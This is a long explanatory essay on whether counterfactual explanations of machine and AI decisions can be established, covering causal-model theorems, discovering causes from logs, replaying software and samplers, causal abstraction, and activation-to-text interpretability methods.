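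The CAMEL team had already studied an agent for which no such variables seemed to exist. The agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies, and it often dodged them at the last moment. The researchers hoped to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy." But when they changed the game, the agent didn't respond consistently. Its score fell sharply when they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player. Druce and colleagues concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and they compare it with an actor who leaves the room because the script says so. Each what-if question still had an answer, because the agent would have made some move in each altered game, but the answers didn't follow any rule that a sentence about enemies could express.

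More varied training helped. In another game, CoinRun, the team trained agents on 10,000 variants. Agents trained with one learning method could then handle 90% of new variants, and those trained with another could handle 80%.

### Whether capable machines contain a causal model

A surrogate comes from outside the machine, but if a capable machine already contained a causal model, engineers might be able to extract it and share it with the people who work with the machine. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, an agent's policy does contain a causal model, but the model describes the agent's environment, not the agent.

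The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. It has these main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score.
- The best decision depends on how likely different conditions are, so the agent can't do well by always choosing the same thing.
- The agent, told what has changed, still chooses well after any of a very large family of interventions. These set or shift any variable in the environment, singly or in random mixtures.

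If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then for almost all tasks of this kind its choices are enough to reconstruct the full causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the score. If it chooses only nearly optimally, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes.

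A simple version of the robot's choice shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the long road takes an extra hour and a flooded bridge delays the robot by three. The bridge floods only if an operator opens a dam upstream, and then with probability q. Engineers tell the robot that the operator will open the dam with probability p, and watch which route it takes as they raise p. The expected delay at the bridge is 3pq hours, so the long road becomes the better choice when pq exceeds 1/3. If the robot switches routes at p = 1/2, the engineers can infer that q, the probability that an open dam causes a flood, is 2/3.

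*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, as those of most robots do. The requirement that agents choose well after every kind of change is harder to relax. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows what can go wrong when people watch an agent in only one environment. It describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and two causal models that the AI might have learned. Both models fit all the observations equally well, but they differ for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment gives these patients good results 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. Nobody could therefore tell from the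 AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for them.

A related theorem covers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues consider an agent that sees the complete state of a finite environment whose rules don't change and in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, where n is greater than 1, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

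|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. The proof uses either-or goals. For example, engineers could ask a robot to attempt a crossing 100 times and either succeed at most k times or succeed more than k times, where its first move commits it to one of the two. If the robot's choice switches at around k = 70 as k increases, its policy implies that a crossing succeeds about 70% of the time.

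This works because any policy is optimal in only some environments, so knowing the policy narrows down what the environment could be. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from the same observation. This doesn't establish that the machine has a component that works like a map, or that it consults one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

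*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops some of the earlier assumptions and covers agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. However, the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The proof also includes no penalty for slowness, so moving about at random is an optimal strategy after the first choice. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

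The 2025 theorem yields a model with less causal knowledge than the model from 2024. It gives the probable results of each action, but not which of two features of the same state causes the other. A robot could reach its goals very well even if its policy couldn't be used to work out whether rain makes the cargo heavy or the reverse.

The clinic worker could not understand the robot's detour from either model alone. She would also need to know the robot's goal and, if the robot is mistaken about the world, its mistaken beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover such beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally given what it believes. If the robot had an old map, the method would then yield a model in which the bridge is closed.

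The extracted model can also answer only some causal questions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that good average performance on suitable prediction tasks is enough to recover the effects of actions, even for agents that choose partly at random. But Nayebi also proves that, in line with Pearl's hierarchy, even exact knowledge of these effects doesn't generally determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action.

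## What evidence can establish a counterfactual claim

A counterfactual can remain unsettled even when the effect of every intervention is known. Two sealed boxes illustrate this. Each has a switch X on the outside, a lamp Y on top and a hidden coin U inside, which the box tosses every round. An operator sets the switch by tossing a fair coin of her own. In the copying box, Y = U, so the lamp matches the hidden coin and the switch has no effect. In the comparing box, Y = X xor U, so the lamp lights when the switch and the hidden coin differ.

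| Switch X | Hidden coin U | Lamp, copying box | Lamp, comparing box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | on | on |
| 1 | 0 | off | on |
| 1 | 1 | on | off |

An observer sees each combination of switch and lamp in a quarter of the rounds, whichever box she has. Experiments don't help her tell the boxes apart. If she holds the switch at 0 or at 1 for a thousand rounds, the lamp lights about half the time with either box. If she forces the lamp on, the switch still follows her own coin.

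If the switch was at 0 and the lamp stayed off in a given round, the hidden coin must have shown 0 in both boxes. If the switch had been at 1 in that round, the lamp would have stayed off in the copying box and lit in the comparing box.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example. In a trial, half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took it and died, he would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second. No trial of this treatment, however large, can show which case is true.

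### The causal hierarchy theorem

Such pairs of models are the normal case. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. A level collapses into a lower one for a given model if every other model that matches the given model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. The theorem states that the models with any such collapse form a set of measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have probability 0 of being one of them.

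The proof for the counterfactual level generalises the trick with the boxes. It takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different responses and swaps those responses with a small probability. This changes some counterfactuals but leaves the result of every experiment the same.

The theorem is about what data can show without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't make causal inference impossible, since much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions under which causal conclusions follow from data. A short note titled *3 layer causal hierarchy* also allows for such assumptions, saying that computing a counterfactual requires either the structural equations or "properties of such models".

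Experiments can also narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose engineers feed the robot wet and dry sensor readings at random, and it takes the long road after 90% of the wet readings and 20% of the dry ones. The share of mornings on which it would take the long road after a wet reading but the bridge after a dry one must be at least 70% (90 − 20) and at most 80%, because only 80% of dry readings lead to the bridge. So if the robot took the long road after a wet reading, the probability that a dry reading would have sent it over the bridge is between 78% and 89%. For the boxes, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

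Machines may also be among the exceptions, where the results of experiments together settle every counterfactual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that this is true of any fully deterministic model, because each experiment has only one possible result. Such models have measure zero among all mathematically possible ones, but that doesn't make them rare among machines, which engineers usually build to behave the same way every time.

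This helps Deignan's argument, which assumes that machines are deterministic. But a deterministic machine looks random to anyone who can't see everything that affects it, so factors missing from the logs have the same effect as the hidden coin. Deignan concedes that a full account of a machine's dynamics would take orders of magnitude more measurements than engineers usually have.

### Building a causal model from logs

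Deignan's procedure starts from a table of synchronised sensor readings and commands, often a couple of hundred columns wide. It uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is, and is 1 bit for a fair coin. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty about one variable disappears when someone learns the value of another. The procedure has four steps:

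1. Divide the range of each variable into equal bins. Choose the number of bins for which the variable's entropy falls furthest below that of an even spread. The idea is that clusters of readings mark the conditions in which the machine usually operates.
2. Link the pairs of variables that share the most mutual information, after correcting for the limited amount of data.
3. Give each link a direction. Use physics where possible. Otherwise, shift one variable's readings in time, find the shift at which the mutual information peaks, and treat the variable that moves earlier as the cause.
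4. Look for redundant variables, such as two sensors that measure the same thing, merge them and repeat.

The choice of bins can hide differences that affect the robot's route. The robot takes the long road when its risk score exceeds 1, so a bin from 0.8 to 1.2 would combine scores that lead to different routes. Deignan's rule is based on the spread of the scores and doesn't account for this threshold.

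The linking step has a larger problem. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

and swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged. Weather and load share 1 bit in the robot's logs, whether rain makes the cargo heavier or heavy cargo makes it rain. Deignan knows this, and chose the measure partly because engineers may not know the direction beforehand.

Other statistics of the same data can fail in the same way. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, three on-off variables form a chain, X to Z to Y, in which each variable copies the one before it with a 10% error rate. A second chain runs in reverse, from Y to Z to X, with the same error rate. Each combination of values occurs as often in one chain as in the other. But if someone switches X on, Y will be on 82% of the time in the first chain and 50% in the second, where X has no effect on Y.

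Pairwise links can also miss a cause. In the comparing box, the switch and the lamp share no information, so step 2 wouldn't link them. Deignan's method also measures how much information groups of variables jointly provide about another variable. That measurement would expose the connection only if the logs included the hidden coin.

The merging rule seems to defeat its own purpose. Deignan would merge two variables when their joint information about a third exceeds the sum of what each provides separately. Suppose two identical thermometers each provide 1 bit about whether a heater is on. Together they still provide 1 bit, less than the sum of 2, so the rule keeps the duplicates apart. The switch and coin of the comparing box provide 0 bits each and 1 bit together, so the rule merges them, although they are different things.

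Causes precede effects, but a time shift between two signals does not establish that the earlier one causes the later one, because an unrecorded variable may affect both. Suppose the robot's battery voltage, which nobody logs, rises and falls at random from one second to the next. A drop darkens the camera image one second later and slows the wheels three seconds later, so in the logs the wheels slow exactly two seconds after every dark image. Mutual information between image brightness and wheel speed peaks at that shift, and a procedure that infers direction from time shifts draws an arrow from the camera to the wheels. That arrow would support the explanation "I would not have slowed down if the image had been brighter." The explanation is false, because the wheels would still slow if a lamp pointed at the camera brightened the image.

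The voltage is a hidden common cause. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) warn that when there are such causes, or when the data come from a biased selection of cases, standard information measures can mislead people who interpret them causally. Their remedy is a version of mutual information that takes the causal structure into account. It is of little use here because Deignan's procedure has to find that structure.

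Deignan warns that hidden variables may explain any relation built from data alone, and recommends collecting more data or studying a narrower range of operating conditions. Logging the voltage would correct the mistake about the wheels, but an engineer could not tell from the camera and wheel readings that a third variable was missing. The engineer would have to suspect the battery for some other reason, or test the link by pointing a lamp at the camera.

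### One-to-one causes and invertible noise

According to Deignan, each value of a cause should give a different value of the effect if counterfactual questions are to have precise answers. Deignan holds that physical relations are naturally one-to-one in this way, so a many-to-one relation usually indicates an imprecise model.

A one-to-one relation needn't be causal. In the battery example, each level of brightness goes with exactly one wheel speed, but neither causes the other. A counterfactual can also be precise without a one-to-one relation. The robot's route rule is many-to-one, because every score above 1 leads to the long road, but it gives a definite route for any score. The rule is ambiguous only when someone tries to work out the score from the fact that the robot took the long road.

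Calculating a counterfactual begins with inferring the background factors from what happened. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) therefore applies the one-to-one condition to the relation between each effect and its background factor, or noise. For any given values of the causes, each value of the noise must produce a different value of the effect, which makes the effect invertible in its noise.

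The robot's score equation, S := 0.02L + 0.5W + U, meets this condition because the load, weather and score together determine U. The equation isn't one-to-one in load and weather, since a 60 kg load in the rain and an 85 kg load in dry weather both give a score of 1.7 + U.

Invertible noise gives engineers a precise answer if they know the equation, but it isn't enough if they have to learn the equation from data. Both sealed boxes have invertible noise, because the switch and the lamp together reveal the coin in each.

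*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a similar example with continuous values. X is a fair coin and U is a random number between 0 and 1. When X = 1, both models set the effect to U. When X = 0, one model sets it to U − 1 and the other to −U. Both models therefore produce identical data, with the effect spread evenly between −1 and 0 when X = 0. If X was 0 and the effect was −0.2, then had X been 1, the effect would have been 0.8 under one model and 0.2 under the other.

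Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two conditions together remove the ambiguity for effects measured by a single number:

- The background factor is independent of the causes.
- Raising the background factor always moves the effect in the same direction, whatever the values of the causes.

Under these conditions, a case keeps its rank when X changes. An effect of −0.2 is higher than 80% of the effects that occur when X = 0. The counterfactual effect must therefore be higher than 80% of those that occur when X = 1, so it is 0.8. The model with −U violates the second condition because a larger U raises the effect when X = 1 and lowers it when X = 0.

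The comparing box also breaks the condition that the noise always pushes the same way, because the lamp follows the coin when the switch is at 0 and does the opposite when it is at 1. Someone who accepts both conditions can therefore conclude that she has the copying box. But she gets this from the conditions, not from the data, and she would be wrong if the box were a comparing box. She needs an independent reason to believe the condition about the noise.

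The first condition fails when a hidden common cause affects both the background factor and the causes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that counterfactuals can still be recovered if the logs contain a suitable extra variable. One kind is independent of the background factor and influences the effect only through the cause, such as the random assignment of users to different versions of a company's software. Another kind accounts for the whole association between the cause and the background factor. Both cases need further technical conditions. The researchers don't know how to extend the simple rule about direction to effects with several dimensions, such as a camera image.

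### Discovering a graph from independence

Another family of methods infers causal structure from which variables become independent when others are known. The philosopher Papineau describes the basic pattern as screening off, in which two correlated variables are no longer correlated among cases with the same value of a third. Suppose the engineers add the battery voltage to the robot's logs, and each sensor has its own random error. Dark images and slow wheels will still be correlated overall, but not among moments with the same earlier voltage. The methods would therefore remove the link between camera and wheels, which a pairwise measure would keep.

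They can sometimes find the direction of an arrow as well. Suppose rain and strong wind occur independently and both raise the risk score. Among mornings with the same high score, rain and wind are related, because if it wasn't raining, the wind was probably strong. That pattern shows the arrows run from rain and wind into the score.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that correlated variables have a causal link. For Papineau, this means that one causes the other, perhaps indirectly, or that they have a common cause. A correlation alone doesn't show which of these is true. The conclusions also depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every causal influence shows up in the correlations, which would fail if, for example, two effects cancelled exactly. The simplest methods also assume that the logs include every common cause.

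Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues note that even if all of this holds, observation alone can only narrow the graph down to a class of graphs that imply the same independences. For example, the chains from X to Y and from Y to X belong to the same class.

Machines can easily violate faithfulness. The switch on the comparing box affects the lamp in every round, yet the two are uncorrelated, so these methods would draw no arrow between them. The one-to-one relations that Deignan prefers are especially hard for this approach. If image brightness copies the voltage perfectly, each screens off the other from the wheels equally well, so the data can't show whether the voltage affects the wheels directly or through the camera.

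Even a correct graph would not be enough for most counterfactuals. An arrow from the switch to the lamp means that the switch can affect the lamp, but it doesn't give the equation that determines what the lamp would have done in a particular round.

### Running the machine again

An engineer can often test a counterfactual claim about software by restoring the program to an earlier state, changing one input and running it again.

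An engineer can often replay a program exactly, even if it uses randomness. Programs usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the comparing box tossed its coin this way, the engineer could replay the round with the old seed and the switch at 1, and watch the lamp light. She wouldn't have to know the equation, infer the background factors or assume anything about the direction of the noise.

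Such a rerun settles what the software would have done, provided nothing else differs. The engineer needs the program's stored memory, all its other inputs and its settings as they were at the time. The engineer can check the record by first rerunning the original case unchanged. If the robot took the long road that morning but takes the bridge in the replay, something is missing from the record.

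A fixed seed can also fail to keep the noise fixed. Suppose that in wet weather the robot's software draws a random number to check a rain sensor for faults. It then draws another to choose between equally good routes. If the reading is changed to dry, the software skips the fault check and uses the first number to choose the route, so a different number affects the route even though the sequence is the same. Engineers can prevent this by giving each random choice its own seed.

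The rerun also shows only how the software responds to the inputs the engineer chooses. To learn what the software would have done on a dry morning, she has to change the load as well as the rain reading, and she needs a model of the world to work out what the load would have been.

#### Live environments and new versions

A counterfactual claim is harder to establish when the machine's actions change what happens next. If the robot had turned towards the bridge, its camera would have recorded a different scene and other drivers would have reacted to the turn, but the log contains neither that scene nor those reactions.

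Video streaming has the same difficulty. Streaming services choose a picture quality every few seconds, and engineers test new rules for choosing it by replaying recorded network speeds. But the speed depends partly on the quality chosen, so replaying the recorded speeds gives biased results. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues learned how the speed depends on picture quality and the connection's hidden capacity. They then inferred the capacity from each log and recomputed the speed for the newly chosen quality. Their condition on direction is plausible here, since extra capacity raises the speed at any picture quality.

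In a simulator, where the true answers could be looked up, the method's average squared error was between 4% and 10% of the error from ordinary replay, depending on the kind of log. The method did best with logs in which the service had sometimes chosen the picture quality at random. Counterfactual questions can therefore be answered in a live environment, but the answers depend on a model of how the environment reacts. That model would have to be far more elaborate for a robot in traffic than for a video player.

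Updates cause a simpler problem. If the robot's software has changed since the detour, a rerun shows what the new version would do, which may help in planning later deliveries but doesn't explain why the robot took the detour. The same is true of a robot that keeps learning from experience, unless its makers save copies of it along the way.

#### Sampled text

The difficulty is easier to isolate in a language model, because its environment can be just a prompt, the text it receives. The model only assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one at random. Different samplers can match the same probabilities exactly and still give different counterfactuals.

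Suppose the robot uses a language model to report the reason for its detour, and three words can come next:

| Word | Probability with the original prompt | Probability with the changed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rain | 20% | 5% |
| flood | 40% | 50% |
| weight | 40% | 45% |

A simple sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a point on it. With the original prompt, "flood" covers 0.20 to 0.60, so a draw of 0.59 picks it. With the changed prompt, "flood" covers 0.05 to 0.55, and the same draw picks "weight". The word changes even though "flood" has become more likely, and by a larger factor than any other word.

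A Gumbel-max sampler takes the logarithm of each word's probability, adds a separate random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly its assigned probability. If the probabilities then change but the random numbers stay fixed, another word can replace the original only if its probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the original word's.

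Under counterfactual stability, a sampler that picked an option would pick it again if that option became more likely relative to the alternatives. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two options, A and B, whose probabilities change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%. If the sampler picked A before, it will pick A again. The general approach goes back to *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019).

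If a system uses one of these samplers and has saved its random numbers, rerunning it with those numbers gives the true answer for that system. Often, though, only the text survives. For this situation, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers random numbers that could have led a Gumbel-max sampler to produce the text, then generates the text again with the same numbers after an intervention on the model. The result is a counterfactual about a system with a Gumbel-max sampler. Whether it also holds for the system that wrote the text depends on how that system made its random choices, which can't be determined from the text.

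*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique for a purpose where that matters less. It takes a piece of student writing, recovers matching random numbers and generates a similar version that would earn a different score. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the recovered numbers keep the new version close to the original. The setting is useful for producing similar texts, but no fact about the student determines its correct value.

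*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) does not hold random numbers fixed. It treats the choice of each word as random, with no hidden factor that would carry over to the imagined case. The probabilities for what the model might have written after a different prompt are therefore the same as when it actually gets that prompt. For the changed prompt in the table, the probability of "flood" would be 50%, compared with 100% with a Gumbel-max sampler and zero with the simple sampler and a draw of 0.59.

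The disagreement shrinks when the changed prompt makes one answer nearly certain. Suppose "bridge" has a probability of 99% after the change, and the model's original word had a probability of 40%. If the random numbers don't depend on the prompt, then among the cases in which the model chose its original word, it would have chosen something other than "bridge" in at most 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5%. The claim that it would have answered "bridge" is therefore at least 97.5% likely to be true with any sampler. An engineer who knows nothing about the sampler can look for such cases by running the changed prompt many times with new seeds.

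## Matching human concepts to a network's internal workings

Suppose a neural network chooses the robot's route, and the robot reports that it took the long road because it judged the bridge too slippery. Engineers can rerun the network with a picture of a dry bridge and see whether the route changes. If it does, the picture affected the choice, but the network may have responded to glare on the planks without estimating slipperiness. The robot's explanation is true only if something inside the network estimated how slippery the bridge was and that estimate led to the choice of the long road.

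A neural network is a learned model made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers, and the last layer gives the output. The network is therefore a causal model, with one equation per neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that engineers know all the low-level causal facts about a network and can measure and change any part of it exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But engineers lack a description of the network that a person can follow.

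### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction relates a detailed causal model to a simple one. The detailed, low-level model is the network. The simple, high-level model has a few variables that people understand, such as "slippery" (yes or no) and the robot's "route", with an equation that sets "route" to the long road when "slippery" is yes. A mapping between the models assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons, translates the group's activations into a value of the variable, and ignores any remaining neurons.

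The mapping from a network's internal workings to human concepts has to discard the right details. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Yablo of a bird that has learned to peck at any red target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. A high-level model that merges all the shades into "red" gives the right counterfactual.

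To test a high-level model, engineers pick an intervention on the network that corresponds to setting a high-level variable, and compare two calculations:

1. Intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the resulting activations into high-level values.
2. Translate the intervention, carry it out on the high-level model, and let that model finish.

If the two always agree, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, with L for the network, H for the high-level model and i for the intervention,

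τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where Solve gives the values of all the variables once the equations have run, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The condition has to hold for every intervention that has a high-level counterpart. When it does, a person can work out "if the robot had judged the bridge safe, it would have crossed" from the simple model, and the answer will also be true of the network. A surrogate model fitted to the robot's behaviour offers no such guarantee, because nobody has compared its inner variables with anything inside the robot.

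### Swapping a partial sum

A network that adds three digits a, b and c makes a convenient example. The hypothesis is that it first adds a and b, then adds c:

- Partial sum: S := a + b
- Total: T := S + c

An interchange intervention tests this by copying an internal state from one run into another. The engineer runs the network on 6, 1, 5 and saves the state that supposedly holds the partial sum, which should be 7. Then she runs the network on 2, 3, 4, where the partial sum is 5 and the total 9, but overwrites that state with the saved one. The high-level model predicts a total of 7 + 4 = 11.

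If the network still gives 9, the copied state has no effect on the total. An output of 12 suggests that the state carries the sum of all three digits, and an output of 8 suggests that it carries b + c, since 2 + (1 + 5) = 8.

A single swap can give the predicted result by luck, even if the hypothesis is wrong. If the saved state had come from 6, 1, 8, the prediction would still be 11, but a network that adds b and c first would also give 2 + (1 + 8) = 11. The two hypotheses make the same prediction for about 7% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs, so the engineer needs many swaps to tell them apart.

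She also has to know which state to copy, and the partial sum may not sit in any single neuron. Suppose the network has one middle layer with two neurons, whose activations are

h₁ = 4S − 3c and h₂ = 3S + 4c

and its output is (h₁ + 7h₂)/25. This network adds correctly, but copying either neuron on its own gives the wrong answer:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 31 | 9 |
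| 6, 1, 5 | 13 | 41 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 4 with h₁ copied in | 13 | 31 | 9.2 |
| 2, 3, 4 with h₂ copied in | 8 | 41 | 11.8 |
| 2, 3, 4 with the partial sum copied in | 16 | 37 | 11 |

For the last row, the engineer computes S = (4h₁ + 3h₂)/25 and c = (4h₂ − 3h₁)/25 from the two activations. She changes S from 5 to 7, leaves c at 4, and converts both values back into activations. The network stores the two quantities along axes that are tilted relative to the h₁ and h₂ axes. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example with a tilt of 20 degrees.

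### Finding an alignment and scoring it

In a real network, nobody knows the tilt in advance, and a layer may have thousands of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the standard way to look for it, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each high-level variable will get.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's axes.
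3. Swap the chosen coordinates between many pairs of inputs, and compare the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network itself unchanged, and repeat.

The search uses only the final outputs, so nobody has to label the internal states. The method doesn't separately check that the coordinates for S translate into the right partial sum.

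The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on new pairs of inputs that make the network produce the predicted output. Scores below 100% are normal, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

Whether a score is good depends on the task. In the adding network, a swap that did nothing would be right about 7% of the time, because two random inputs have the same partial sum that often. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing is right half the time. Even when the score is 94%, someone asking about a single decision can't be sure it isn't in the other 6%. The engineer can reduce that uncertainty by running swaps on the input from that morning.

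### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly rigid kind of mapping. The general definition allows any reversible translation of a layer's activations, however convoluted, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes the test almost worthless. With unrestricted mappings, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that performs the task, given some further conditions:

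- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

For example, an odd way to add three digits is to compute the difference D := a − b, then the total T := D + 2b + c. For 2, 3, 4 this gives −1 + 6 + 4 = 9. Replacing D with 5, its value for the input 6, 1, 5, should change the total to 5 + 6 + 4 = 15. Now suppose a network never computes a difference but keeps all three digits in its middle layer. A flexible mapping can treat the combination "D from one input, everything else from another" as a new state that no real input produces. It can then translate that combination into any network state, including the one for 5, 5, 5, which leads to 15. If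 the mapping does this for every pair of inputs, the claim that the network subtracts first gets a perfect score because the mapping has done the arithmetic.

This trick fails on the two-neuron network because the network discards information. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 put it in the same state, so no mapping could recover a difference of −1 for one and 1 for the other. The trick is harder to rule out in large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct before training, if one ignores rounding.

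Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such mappings. In one task, a language model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. The text breaks off after saying that Kristi gave something "to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, the order in which the names recur. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers, and only the two larger sizes learned the task. But with a flexible mapping, models of every size scored 100% before they had any training, when their numbers were still random. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave it a nearly perfect score at every stage.

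A small network for comparing pairs of inputs gave a similar result. With rotations as the mappings, two proposed algorithms matched the network much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the intermediate results. With flexible mappings, this difference disappeared. An algorithm that began by copying the first input still scored near 50% with every mapping the team tried. Further experiments suggested that the mapping was too small to extract the information, so even this failure is weak evidence about the network.

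#### Restricting the mapping

An obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. The strictest option, assigning whole neurons to concepts, would have missed the partial sum in the two-neuron network, but rotations and other linear mappings would have found it. In the language-model experiment, the linear mapping's score roughly followed the largest model's progress in training and came close to 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

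Restricting the mapping brings the opposite risk, because networks seem to store some concepts non-linearly and a search limited to rotations could miss them. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to believe the concepts are stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed rule for doing so.

Work from late 2026 makes strict mappings look more promising. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because some appeared to mix unrelated concepts, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in early networks and weak tools for studying them. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, reports that ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons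 in that model's last layer easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that using neurons to steer what language models wrote worked about as well as methods that need training. Steering is the more relevant evidence here because it changes the network instead of only describing it. If neurons are good enough, researchers don't have to fit a rotation, so a match with human concepts is much less likely to be a product of the fitting.

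Linear readouts are also improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary results for a tool that uses one linear mapping per layer to list the concepts a language model is representing midway through its computation. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor. A readout is only an observation, so testing whether the model uses the listed concepts requires a swap or some other intervention.

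#### Demanding generalisation

Engineers can also require a mapping to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned version will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low, apparently because it had overfitted to particular names.

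How the test examples differ from the ones used to fit the mapping matters, because the flexible mappings had done well on new sentences with familiar names. An engineer who fits a mapping for "slippery" to pictures of ten bridges should test it on pictures of other bridges rather than more pictures of the same ten. She can also repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If "slippery" scores just as well there, the score is no evidence that the trained network uses the concept.

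### Turning internal activity into text

Alignment search tests a hypothesis that someone already has, but for a large language model, the harder part may be thinking of the right one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method from Anthropic that generates hypotheses. It uses two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a layer's activations into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activations from that text alone.

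Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check the text describing a network's activations, because nobody knows what the activations encode. Instead, they judge the text by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it. They train both the copy of the model that writes the text and the copy that reconstructs the activations to make the reconstruction more accurate. In the published tests, the reconstructor's squared error was 20 to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

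The text can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate, because the two copies could in principle develop a code that looks like English but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training goal does not require readable or faithful text. They rely instead on first training both copies on ordinary summaries and on a penalty that discourages drift. The objection about flexible mappings seems to apply fully here, since two whole language models are about as flexible as a mapping can get. Interventions provide better evidence of whether the text is true.

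In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and changed related words to fit, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, which they applied to the model. About half the time, the model then ended its line as expected from the edit. This method is similar to an interchange intervention but less strict. The text describes something that affects the output, but the match is far from exact.

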